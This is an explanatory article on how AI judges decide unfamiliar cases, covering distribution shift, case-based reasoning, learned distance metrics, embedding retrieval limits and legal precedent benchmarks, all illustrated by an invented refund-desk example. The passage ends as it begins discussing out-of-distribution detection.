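# How AI judges can decide unfamiliar cases: past cases, analogy and distance measures

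## AI judges and unfamiliar cases

An AI judge is a computer system that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict or a score. The case may be a contract dispute, a refund claim, a post that a user has reported, or an answer that another AI system wrote. Developers build these systems from past cases, either by training a model on old decisions or by storing the decisions in a case base for the system to look up. This works best when a new case resembles the old ones. An unfamiliar case differs from them in a way that could change the right verdict. Methods for dealing with unfamiliar cases include distance measures, analogy, and handing the case to a person.

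### Where AI judges work

Courts and arbitration are the most formal settings. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision of a neutral private individual. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association and its international division reported that they had trained the system on their own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) put the number of awards at more than 1,500. The system summarises the claims, analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator edits and issues.

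The tool has a short track record. It had not produced its first award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association's current page, AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, lists both commercial and construction disputes, and says that in early results for construction, cases closed 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. Those figures do not show how often the drafts were right. Relying heavily on a draft also carries a legal risk. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

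Claims desks and content moderation are a second setting, where the judge applies an organisation's written rules to many small cases. Written rules rarely foresee everything. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued the same about the high-level principles that developers write for AI behaviour. Communities differ in their values, and a general principle often doesn't settle conflicts between values in particular situations. They proposed storing concrete cases, with people's judgments on them, as precedents alongside the written policy. Their first repository covered requests for legal advice. They collected 33 questions and asked 20 legal experts which facts would change the proper response. For example, when the owner of a mobile game company asked about legal strategy, the experts wanted to know whether any users were minors and whether the company operated in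 states with a privacy law.

In the third setting, language models grade the output of other models. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on finding arguments in US court opinions, gives the usual reasons for using these judges: they handle large volumes, cover many kinds of task and can explain their scores in plain language. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) separates the "task models" that answer legal questions from the "judge models" that score the answers. Its experiments tune a task model's instructions using one judge's feedback, then have a different judge score the results, because judges differ in disposition and instructions that improve scores from one judge may not improve scores from another.

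In all three settings, the judge receives a description and returns a verdict, using a standard drawn mostly from earlier human decisions. The judge is also given the facts, which makes it easy to overlook how much work goes into establishing them. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that training a model on legal texts does not help it establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. The settings differ in what the judge may do when it has no good answer. Linna and Linna note that a court must rule even where the law has a gap, whereas a refund desk can pass the claim to a supervisor.

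### A refund desk

Take an invented example. A lodging platform runs a refund desk, and its staff describe each claim by factors, meaning stated fact patterns that favour one side. Three factors favour a refund:

- p1: the guest could not enter
- p2: the defect was in the host's control
- p3: the guest reported the problem promptly

Two favour denial:

- d1: the guest caused the problem
- d2: the cause was outside the host's control

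The case base holds three decided cases, A, B and C. Case N has just come in.

| Case | What happened | For refund | For denial | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A worn mechanical lock would not open | p1, p2, p3 | none | Refunded |
| B | The guest lost the key | p1 | d1 | Denied |
| C | The power failed while the guest was inside | p3 | d2 | Denied |
| N | A smart lock shut the guest out after its maker's software update | p1, p3 | d2 | Open |

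Case N is awkward because the guest had nowhere to sleep and the host did nothing wrong. No past case pairs p1 with d2.

### How a case can be unfamiliar

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now meets. It helps to keep two things apart: how often each kind of case turns up, and which verdict is right for given facts. Either can change. There are five ways for a case to be unfamiliar, each with an example from the refund desk:

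- A rare mix of known features could have appeared in the training data but seldom did. A guest loses the key on the same night that the lock jams.
- Changed frequencies mean that the same kinds of case arrive in different proportions. After a storm, power cuts rise from one claim in fifty to one in three.
- A changed link between facts and right verdict means that the same facts now call for another decision. A new law makes hosts answerable for power cuts, so the facts of case C now earn a refund.
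- A new combination of known parts joins parts that had all appeared before but had no chance of appearing together. The platform used to list only homes with mechanical locks, which no distant company could disable, and now it lists smart ones.
- An out-of-support case is of a kind that had no chance of appearing in the training data at all. A guest wants money back for a room that an AI assistant booked without permission, on a platform that had never admitted such assistants.

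The "support" of a distribution is the set of cases that have some chance of occurring under it. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a test distribution as out of support when some set of cases has a probability above zero in testing and exactly zero in training. A new combination is a special case of this. The paper treats it separately because it is sometimes solvable. It proves a limit on the error under certain conditions on the data and on how the parts interact.

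A change in how often each kind of case occurs can change how reliable a judge's verdicts are, even when every kind is familiar. Suppose a grading model passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Its builders test it on 100 answers, half of them correct. It passes 45 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so 82 percent of its passes are deserved. If it then grades 100 answers of which only 10 are correct, it passes 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so only 33 percent of its passes are deserved, although the grader behaves as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this situation and explains that it is common because people often assemble the calibration set to study and measure the judge's errors, while the test set follows realistic use.

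When the link between facts and verdicts changes, an AI judge needs knowledge from outside its case base, and in law it also needs dates. Linna and Linna describe the general rule that a court applies the version of a statute in force when the events took place, subject to transitional provisions that may bring different parts of a new law into force at different times. Two claims with otherwise identical facts can therefore deserve opposite verdicts if the events happened a week apart, but a judge that compares facts and ignores dates will treat them alike.

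A case's label depends partly on how someone describes it. N is a new combination if it is described by its factors, because p1, p3 and d2 all occur in the case base and only the pairing of p1 with d2 is missing. But a description in ordinary words would include the software update, which resembles nothing in the three past cases, and that would make N out of support. A good set of factors can turn an out-of-support case into a new combination, but it drops details that may matter. With so few cases on file, the desk also cannot tell whether a missing pairing was impossible before or just rare.

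### What a low error rate leaves open

Builders usually test a judge by splitting the past cases at random, training it on one part and measuring its error rate on the other, held-out part. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the held-out cases and the judge errs on a fraction eᵢ of that kind, the held-out error rate is a weighted average, the sum of pᵢeᵢ over all kinds.

Suppose the shares change to qᵢ while the right verdicts and the judge's error rate on each kind stay the same. If no kind becomes more than κ times as common as it was, the new error is at most κ times the old one. For example, a judge with a held-out error of 2 percent will err on at most 10 percent of cases if no kind becomes more than five times as common. This bound covers changed frequencies and, weakly, rare mixes. A mix that makes up one held-out case in a thousand adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the error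 even if the judge gets every such case wrong. The remedy for rare mixes is to collect more cases from the same source and look at the rare ones separately.

More data of the same sort does not help with a new combination or any other out-of-support case. Such a case's share of the held-out cases is zero, so no finite κ exists, and the judge's error on it can be anything from 0 to 100 percent without changing the average error. Netanyahu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated robot that learns to reach goals in one region of space. A neural network is likely to do well on new goals in that region, but its predictions outside the region can be arbitrarily poor unless the builder adds further knowledge of the problem.

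When a change in the law alters which verdict follows from the same facts, the test fails for a different reason. The held-out cases were decided under the old law, so an AI judge that reproduces that law perfectly makes no errors on the test but then decides every affected case wrongly.

The refund desk shows how little a perfect score can settle. Consider two rules:

- Refund if the guest could not enter and did not cause the problem.
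- Refund if the defect was in the host's control.

Both rules grant A a refund and deny one to B and C, as the staff did. A thousand more cases with the same factors as A, B and C would not distinguish the two rules. They disagree on N, where the lockout rule grants the refund and the host-control rule denies it. A model trained on such data may learn either rule, and nobody can tell which from its held-out error. Language models that grade other models have a related problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on the outputs of others.

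### The case-based reasoning cycle

A trained model blends its past cases into its parameters, where nobody can easily pick out the one that produced a verdict. Case-based reasoning keeps the cases whole. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out the standard account as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
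3. Revise the proposal after a check.
4. Retain whatever may help with later problems.

The method had already worked in industry by then. Aamodt and Plaza report that the shipbuilder General Dynamics first wrote a rule-based program for choosing and fitting valves, found it brittle and hard to maintain, and replaced it with a case-based one. Between December 1990 and September 1991, the company handled 20,000 problems that standard procedures did not cover. But these problems tended to recur, so the result is better evidence for reusing familiar cases than for deciding unfamiliar ones.

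The cycle gives little more than the order of work. Aamodt and Plaza say that no case-based method suits every domain, and a builder has to make decisions at every step and choose what a stored case should contain before the cycle starts. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation with each diagnosis and reused it later. If the refund desk stores only factors and outcomes, it has no record of why A ended in a refund.

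To retrieve past cases, the builder has to choose a measure of similarity and the minimum similarity that counts as a match. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who sees a patient and remembers an earlier one. The memory is useful if the two patients share symptoms, but not if they share only a hair colour. A search for the word "lock" would retrieve A for N. A count of shared factors would rank A (p1 and p3) and C (p3 and d2) equally, although those cases ended differently.

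Reuse may mean copying the old solution or adapting it. In Aamodt and Plaza's terms, transformational adaptation changes the old solution by rules tied to the differences between the cases, while derivational adaptation repeats the method that led to the old solution. Even if the desk has settled on A as its precedent, the result for N depends on which approach it uses. Copying A gives a full refund. A transformational rule might halve the refund whenever the cause was outside the host's control. If the staff refunded A because the host had neglected the lock, derivational adaptation means asking whether the host was also at fault in N. The desk would then deny the refund, because the host had no part in the maker's update.

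The next step is to check the proposal. Aamodt and Plaza list trying it in the real world, asking a teacher and running a simulation. They add that a medical treatment can take from a few hours to several months to show its effect, and that a system may store the case in the meantime if it marks it as not yet evaluated. Verdicts are harder to check than treatments because they have no observable result like a patient's recovery. A refund desk will mostly depend on a supervisor or an appeal to check its verdicts, much as the AAA depends on its human arbitrators.

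Last, the system decides what to keep. It can add the new case, merge it with an old one, record a failure to avoid repeating it, or change the weight of the features that led to a good or bad match. The main danger for an AI judge is storing its own unchecked verdicts. If the desk wrongly denies N and files the denial as an ordinary precedent, the next guest locked out by a software update will match N almost perfectly, and the desk will repeat its mistake with more apparent support than before.

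## Measuring how close two cases are

An AI judge that works from past cases has to find the ones relevant to a new claim, and most systems do this by measuring distance. The builder chooses which features of each case to record as a list of numbers, and a formula for the distance between two lists. The system then retrieves the nearest past cases. Both the features and the formula can change the verdict, but people easily mistake the recorded features for a neutral description of the facts.

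### Why similarity needs chosen features

Suppose the refund desk tried to avoid choosing features and instead counted everything that two cases have in common. Each possible feature picks out the group of cases that have it. For instance, "The guest could not enter" picks out A, B and N. Four cases allow 2⁴ = 16 groups, including the empty group and the group of all four.

A grouping that contains both N and A can include or omit each of B and C, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such groupings: {A, N}, {A, B, N}, {A, C, N} and {A, B, C, N}. N and C also share four: {C, N}, {A, C, N}, {B, C, N} and {A, B, C, N}. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so any two of the four cases share exactly four groupings. By this count, N is as similar to B, where the guest lost the key, as it is to A or C.

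This result is the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969. For n cases, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² groupings. The name comes from Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

Counting only the desk's five factors, rather than arbitrary groupings, doesn't solve the problem if the desk also counts every feature it could build from those factors with "and", "or" and "not". Five yes-or-no factors give 32 possible descriptions of a case. Each built-up feature is either true or false of each description, so there are 2³² such features, about 4.3 billion. Any two different descriptions match on exactly half of them. So although N differs from C in one factor and from B in three, it matches both on the same number of built-up features. One case becomes more similar to N than the other only when somebody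 decides which features count, for example that "could not enter" does and "could not enter or reported late, but not both" does not.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in a 1972 essay, cited here in its French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He also considers the natural fix, which is to weight shared properties by their importance, but he objects that importance changes with the context and with the interests of whoever is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger cares about where a bag is going and whose it is. It therefore makes no sense to ask which two bags are most alike without saying who is comparing them and why.

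Goodman adds that the word "similar" is redundant once people name the respect in which two things are similar. Calling A and N similar in that the guest could not enter just means that in both cases the guest could not enter. He applies this to prediction too. The future will resemble the past in some way whatever happens, because some curve runs through all the earlier points on a graph and the next one, wherever it falls. The refund desk's lockout rule and host-control rule are like two such curves, since both fit A, B and C but give different answers for N. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups the ugly duckling with Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a set date and blue otherwise. It traces both to logic and language and proves a general theorem that covers them.

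Similarity is still useful. Rissland (2006), in *AI and Similarity*, accepts that it depends on one's goal, and concludes that which features to record depends on the context and which distance to use depends on the kind of similarity one wants to emphasise. Staff handling refunds want to know who should bear a cost. A maintenance team with the same case base would want to see N next to other software faults, and would care little whether the guest reported it promptly.

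Rissland also describes a difficulty with treating cases as points in a space. Many concepts, especially legal ones, have holes, which are exceptions surrounded by cases that come out the other way. For example, a lockout claim may sit between two refunded ones but still deserve a denial because the platform had warned that guest about the update a week earlier. The nearest past case gives the wrong answer there until somebody adds a feature for warnings or records an exception nearby.

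### Putting weights on the factors

Once the desk has settled on its five factors, it can write each case as a list over (p1, p2, p3, d1, d2), with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

- A = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)
- N = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)

A general formula for the distance between two such lists x and y is

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

Here x − y is the list of differences and M is a five-by-five table of weights. The entries on M's diagonal set how much each factor counts on its own, and the other entries adjust for pairs of factors. The builder must choose M so that the result is never negative. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the squared distance is the number of factors on which the two cases differ. In a learned metric, a program fits M to examples of similar and dissimilar cases.

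| Past case | Factors that differ from N | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, weight 4 on p1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p2, d2 | 2 | 2 | Refunded |
| B | p3, d1, d2 | 3 | 3 | Denied |
| C | p1 | 1 | 4 | Denied |

With equal weights, the nearest case is C, so the desk denies the refund. If being locked out counts four times as much as anything else, A becomes the nearest case and the desk pays. The facts of N are the same in both columns. A is nearer than C exactly when the weight on p1 is greater than the weights on p2 and d2 together. The dispute over N is whether this inequality holds, and someone has to settle that before the distances can be used to decide the case.

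The off-diagonal entries of M also affect the distance. Factors p2 and d2 both record who controlled the cause of the problem, so equal weights count one disagreement twice and put A at a squared distance of 2 from N. If the builder puts 0.5 in the two cells that pair p2 with d2, that squared distance falls by 1, because N and A differ on these factors in opposite directions. A and C then tie at 1, so the denial under equal weights came from counting the disagreement twice.

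### Learning the distance from examples

Few builders would want to set such weights by hand for thousands of features. They can instead collect triplets. Each consists of a reference case x, a case x⁺ that should lie near it, and a case x⁻ that should lie further away. The triplet loss is

max(0, d(x, x⁺)² − d(x, x⁻)² + m)

where m is a margin, the amount by which the dissimilar case should be further off. The loss is zero once the triplet satisfies the margin. Until then, training changes the weights to bring it down.

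Suppose a supervisor rules that N belongs with A, not C, and the builder sets m and all the weights to 1. The loss is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. While the loss is above zero, it equals the weight on p2, plus the weight on d2, minus the weight on p1, plus 1. Each training step of size 0.25 therefore subtracts 0.25 from each of the weights on p2 and d2 and adds 0.25 to the weight on p1. After three steps, the weight on p1 is 1.75 and the weights on p2 and d2 are 0.25 each. N is now 0.5 from A and 1.75 from C, and the loss is zero.

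The weights now satisfy the triplet, but one ruling has reduced the weight on the host's control almost to zero. The supervisor may have meant something much narrower, for instance that software faults are a risk of the host's business. A few thousand triplets would constrain the weights better, provided they include cases that distinguish between the possible readings of each ruling.

The same loss can train embeddings. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, the builder computes distances between these lists, and training adjusts the network's parameters instead of five weights. The network forms its own features from the text, so the builder doesn't have to write down the factors. However, people can't read those features afterwards, so they can't argue about them the way they could argue about whether p1 deserves a weight of 4.

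Many builders compare each text with a large number of dissimilar ones at once. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, used a loss of this type called InfoNCE. For a query with similarity sᵢ to document i, the loss is

−log( Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) over the relevant documents ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) over all documents )

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. Training lowers the loss by pulling relevant documents towards the query and pushing the rest away.

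The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, one multiplies the embeddings entry by entry, adds the products to get the dot product, and divides that by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking. On the raw factor lists, N has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with C and 0.67 with A. The desk must still decide how to weight the factors if it uses cosine similarity instead of distance.

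### How learned distances fail on new kinds of case

A learned metric gets its weights from past rulings, so training can't determine the right weight for a feature that had the same value in every past case. The difference in that feature is zero in every triplet, so its weight drops out of the triplet loss. Training then leaves the weight at its starting value, or shrinks it towards zero if the builder penalises large weights. For example, before the platform listed smart locks, "a distant company can disable the lock" was false for every claim on file. When a claim first makes it true, the feature's weight reflects a default setting rather than evidence from past rulings.

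Weights can also become outdated when the law changes. Once the new law on power cuts applies, d2 should no longer make denial of those claims more likely, but further training on the stored triplets only fits the weights more closely to the old law.

A distance measure can also fail to separate a new kind of case from an old one. Suppose a flood closes the road to the property, and a guest who cannot get there reports it promptly. This claim has p1, p3 and d2, the same as N, so its distance from N is zero whatever M contains. Embeddings describe cases in more detail, but triplet training does not reward the network for keeping a detail that does not help to order the training cases. If a new kind of claim differs from an old kind only in such a detail, the network can give both the same embedding.

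In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) illustrate how much accuracy can suffer when cases with identical features have different outcomes. They fitted a decision tree, which splits cases by tests such as "aged 21 or under", and used the tests as yes-or-no features for a case-based reasoning program. A past case counted as relevant if the new case had all its features. On COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records of US defendants and whether they reoffended, some defendants with different outcomes ended up with identical features. The program's accuracy on the test set, averaged over the settings tried, was 49 percent when it kept these conflicting cases, 57 percent when they were removed, and 64 percent when it kept only the majority outcome for each set of features.

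The majority rule was a sensible fix because those test records came from the same source as the training records. It would work badly for a refund desk that has just begun to receive a new kind of claim. The first few smart-lock refunds would have the same description as many older denials, so the program would discard those refunds as noise.

Cosine similarity also depends on how the model was built. Suppose a builder trains a model so that the dot product of a claim's embedding and a past case's embedding predicts whether the case is relevant. If the builder then multiplies the first number in every past case's embedding by 10 and divides the first number in every claim's embedding by 10, the dot products and the model's predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarities between past cases can change. For example, a past case with embedding (1, 1) initially has a cosine similarity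 of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the rescaling, it has a similarity of 0.995 with the first and 0.10 with the second. If the training objective depends only on dot products, both sets of embeddings fit it equally well, and incidental settings such as the penalty on large values determine which set the model learns.

According to Weller and colleagues, nearly all leading retrieval models use embeddings of fixed length 1. Training on such embeddings rules out this rescaling, but the cosine still depends on which pairs the builder chose to call similar. A score of 0.8 from one model is therefore not comparable to 0.8 from another, and a threshold that suited last year's model may not suit its replacement.

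### What one embedding cannot represent

The failures described so far come from training, but an embedding's number of dimensions also sets a limit that training cannot remove. If three past cases lie on a line in the order A, B, C, the two nearest neighbours of any new case on that line are either A and B or B and C, never A and C, because B is between them. If a claim needs both A and C as precedents, a one-dimensional embedding cannot retrieve that pair. A second dimension solves the problem by allowing B to move off the line. With more cases and longer lists of precedents, the embedding needs more dimensions.

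Weller and colleagues derived a bound from this. Suppose n documents have embeddings of length 1 in d dimensions, and for every set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. For that query, each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by a margin of at least 2γ. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take two different sets S and T, with queries u and w. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S.
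2. Query u scores i at least 2γ above j, and query w scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − w)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of i and j.
3. The difference vᵢ − vⱼ has a length of at most 2, so u and w must lie at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
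5. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the number of balls, and hence the number of sets, is at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

There are C(n, k) possible sets of k documents out of n, so the number of dimensions d must be at least log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ). With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible set of 10 takes at least 52 dimensions. Sets of 100 take at least 425, and sets of 1,000 take at least 3,296. Weller and colleagues note that web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions and that the largest research embeddings have about 4,096.

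These figures are minimums, and embeddings need more dimensions in practice. The team also optimised embeddings directly on the test answers, without a language model, which gives the best result any real model could achieve. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the theoretical minimum is 4 dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can handle all pairs among about 4 million documents.

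They then built a test called LIMIT from very plain text. Each of 50,000 documents lists things that a named person likes, and each of 1,000 queries is a question about who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and nearly every pair of those 46 is the answer to some query. The leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to place even 20 percent of the right documents in their top 100. When the team kept only those 46 documents, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60 percent of the right documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly.

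The numbers do not support attributing the models' failures on LIMIT to the theorem. For pairs among 50,000 documents, the bound comes to only 9 dimensions, and direct optimisation fitted the 46-document version in 12. The models had between 1,024 and 4,096, which was enough to represent the answers, but they failed to do so. Weller and colleagues themselves mention other weaknesses in the architecture. Training on LIMIT-style examples with other attributes raised one model's recall in the top ten from near zero to only 2.8 percent. It learned the task only when the team trained it on the test queries.

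For an AI judge, the finding matters most when a new case needs precedents that no earlier case needed together. N needs both A, on lockouts, and C, on causes outside the host's control. An embedding model trained on older claims has seen no example of a claim that should be close to both. The theorem cannot be used to predict which combinations will fail, and it does not cover a search that is allowed to miss a few items.

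Matching words directly is one way around the limit. BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT because it uses one dimension per word. But when the team replaced the attributes with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89 percent, while the score of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 39 percent. Guests at a refund desk likewise use different words for the same fault, such as "the door was dead" and "we got shut out". A common compromise is to use embeddings or word matching to produce a shortlist, then have a stronger model read the new case alongside each candidate, although that model can only choose from the shortlist.

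### How well embeddings find legal precedents

Law offers a good test of these measures because judgments cite the earlier cases they rely on. Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026) used these citations in *UK-PRBENCH* to test how well models retrieve individual paragraphs. From 64,284 UK judgments, they took paragraphs that cite a specific paragraph of an earlier case and replaced the citation with a placeholder so that models couldn't match on the case name. The model then had to find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates, which included other paragraphs from the same precedent.

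The best off-the-shelf embedding models ranked the cited paragraph first for 40 percent of the 4,403 test queries and in the top 50 for about 80 percent. That is adequate for a shortlist but poor for a judge that decides from the single nearest precedent. Adding the paragraphs before and after worsened the results of every off-the-shelf model, and the best score for first place dropped to 30 percent. Premasiri and Ranasinghe point out that uncited paragraphs may also be relevant, so some of the apparent misses may be usable precedents.

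The queries in *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) look more like what a member of the public would ask. The data set contains 6,294 legal claims in everyday language, which a language model wrote from expert summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases. Given a claim, a system has to find the case or cases that settle it. Before any training on the task, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B put 30 percent of the right cases in first place. BM25 managed 12 percent, because it matches words and laypeople often use different words from courts.

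Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in India. In *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval*, they searched 1,727 candidate judgments for the ones cited in each of 237 query judgments. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 if a query's first result is relevant, ½ if the first relevant result comes second, and so on. TF-IDF, another formula based on shared words, scored 0.74, while their own four-stage pipeline, which combined word matching with neural models trained on legal text, scored 0.61. Here the queries were whole judgments, written in the vocabulary of courts. Together, CaseFacts and the Indian study suggest that builders should check how much wording new cases share with old ones before choosing a method.

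Sha and colleagues also compared judgments part by part, using labels that mark facts, arguments, statutes, precedents and the reasons for the decision. They found that similar reasons contributed most to the overall similarity of truly relevant pairs, while similar facts contributed most for pairs that only looked relevant. Citing the same statute contributed about equally in both groups, so it didn't help distinguish them.

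Two claims can be close in embedding space and still contradict each other. To find contradictions between claims from different cases, Putta and colleagues sampled pairs evenly across the range of cosine similarities and had a language model check them. Of the contradictions it found, 95 percent had a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95, while 95 percent of the claims that restated each other fell between 0.80 and 0.97. These ranges overlap so much that no threshold could separate precedents that support a claim from precedents that refute it. This makes sense because a holding and the later holding that overrules it concern the same subject and use nearly the same words. An AI judge that copies the verdict of the nearest case may therefore copy one that a court has since reversed.

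*What the Scores Miss* (2026) reports a related problem from a drafting tool for UK judges, which suggests sentences from about 4,000 earlier judgments. The developers built four versions that added different background details to each sentence before embedding it. For each version, they graded ten suggestions for each of eight test texts on whether they were real legal analogies, and a legal expert corrected the grades. Suggestions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more were often near-verbatim repeats of the input. The version with the highest average similarity, 0.67, came second in the expert's ranking, behind one that averaged 0.65. The test was small, but the same problem can occur in any similarity search. If many judgments quote the same famous passage, a search can return it ten times, and one authority will look like ten independent ones. Finding a case that shares the new one's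 structure but little of its wording requires methods of analogy rather than a better cosine measure.

The labels used to score retrieval also have faults. Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, tested retrieval on decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. They counted two decisions as similar if the court's staff had given them overlapping keywords, giving rare keywords more weight. To check these labels, they took five decisions on whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects who refuse to give a DNA sample. Under the stricter of their two thresholds, seven of the ten pairs would count as dissimilar. Low absolute scores on such a test are therefore weak evidence that the search is poor, although comparing models on the same labels is still useful.

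### Whether training on legal data closes the gap

Novotna and Harasta compared a specialist model with a generalist one. The specialist was a BERT model, an older and fairly small type of language model, which they trained from scratch on about 30,000 of the court's decisions. The generalist was an OpenAI embedding model, which they used without adjustment. Both received only the facts section of each decision. On 2,000 queries, 26 percent of the generalist's top ten results were relevant under the looser threshold, against 7 percent of the specialist's. Giving the specialist the full decisions raised its share to 11 percent. The specialist had been trained to fill in missing words and never on pairs of similar decisions, so it had no direct training in what makes two cases alike.

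Training on such pairs is a fairer test of what legal data can add. Two of the studies did this, each with three passes through the training set. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked items that were correct before and after this training.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseFacts | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 30 | 54 |
| CaseFacts | bge-base-en-v1.5 | 22 | 34 |
| CaseFacts | MiniLM-L6-v2 | 15 | 24 |
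| UK-PRBench | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 29 | 54 |
| UK-PRBench | dinghy-law-4b-v1 (a legal model) | 40 | 36 |
| UK-PRBench | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 40 | 31 |
| UK-PRBench | snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 36 | 11 |
| UK-PRBench | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 36 | 3 |

Legal training raised Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score by 24 points on one test and lowered it by 33 on the other. The two studies used different data and different training methods. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same settings for every model, with a loss that developers normally use for sparse embeddings, which consist mostly of zeros. Putta and colleagues used an InfoNCE-type loss. The collapses in the UK study are therefore weak evidence against legal training itself, but they show that fine-tuning can ruin a good general model, so a builder needs to test it again afterwards. The effect of the settings also depended on the input.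 When the UK queries included the neighbouring paragraphs, training raised Qwen3-Embedding-4B from 27 to 49 percent.

Pretraining on legal text did not always help either. After the same fine-tuning on single paragraphs, Legal-BERT, which had this pretraining, ranked the cited paragraph first for 30 percent of the UK queries, while an ordinary BERT model did so for 42 percent.

The gains in CaseFacts are large, but they are little evidence of how well a model would handle unfamiliar cases. The training and test claims came from the same generator and the same 3,299 judgments. They were split by claim rather than by judgment, so a test claim can concern a case that was also used in training.

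A trained ranker can do much worse when conditions change. One built by Sha and colleagues had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 on validation queries held out from its own training data, but only 0.14 on the official test. Much of the drop probably comes from how they built their data. Each query had about six relevant judgments and as many irrelevant ones, so a random order would have put a relevant one first half the time. In the official test, each query had about seven relevant judgments among 1,727. The same problem affected the grading model, which looked reliable until correct answers became rare.

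Another of their rankers learned from the wrong labels, which came from a language model. For each pair of cases, the model had marked whether the reasoning in the older judgment supported the facts of the newer one. The ranker reproduced those labels well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.82, but it did slightly worse than BM25 at finding the cases that courts had actually cited. Combining its scores with BM25's worked slightly better than using either alone. To test a learned distance, a builder has to use it to rank the whole case base for the kinds of claims the desk now receives, then compare the results with decisions that people made for their own reasons.

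## Detecting a case that is unlike the past ones

A search for the nearest past case always returns one, however strange the new case is, so an AI judge also needs a way to tell whether the nearest case is near enough. Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. Detectors that work by distance mostly follow the same steps:

1. Convert every past case into an embedding and store it.
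2. Take some familiar cases that are not in the store, and compute how far each one lies from the stored cases.
3. Choose a threshold that most of these held-out cases fall below, usually 95 percent of them.
4. Compute the same distance for each new case, and flag the case if it exceeds the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out claims, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance. The builder has to keep these claims out of the store, because a stored claim is at distance zero from itself and would lower the threshold.

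None of the steps uses an unfamiliar case, which is convenient because nobody can collect examples of what has not happened yet. But as a result, the threshold only controls how often the detector flags familiar cases. How many unfamiliar cases it catches depends on where they fall.

### Two ways to score the distance

The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest past case. If k is 1, a single odd claim in the store can make every new claim near it look familiar. A larger k requires several neighbours, but it can make rare kinds of case look unfamiliar even when the store holds a few of them. If the store holds only four claims about locks and k is 5, every new lock claim will look far away.

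The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far a case lies from the average past case, relative to how much past cases vary. Its square is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new embedding, μ is the average of the past ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how features vary together. This is the general distance formula from the previous section with M = Σ⁻¹, so the spread of the past cases sets the weights.

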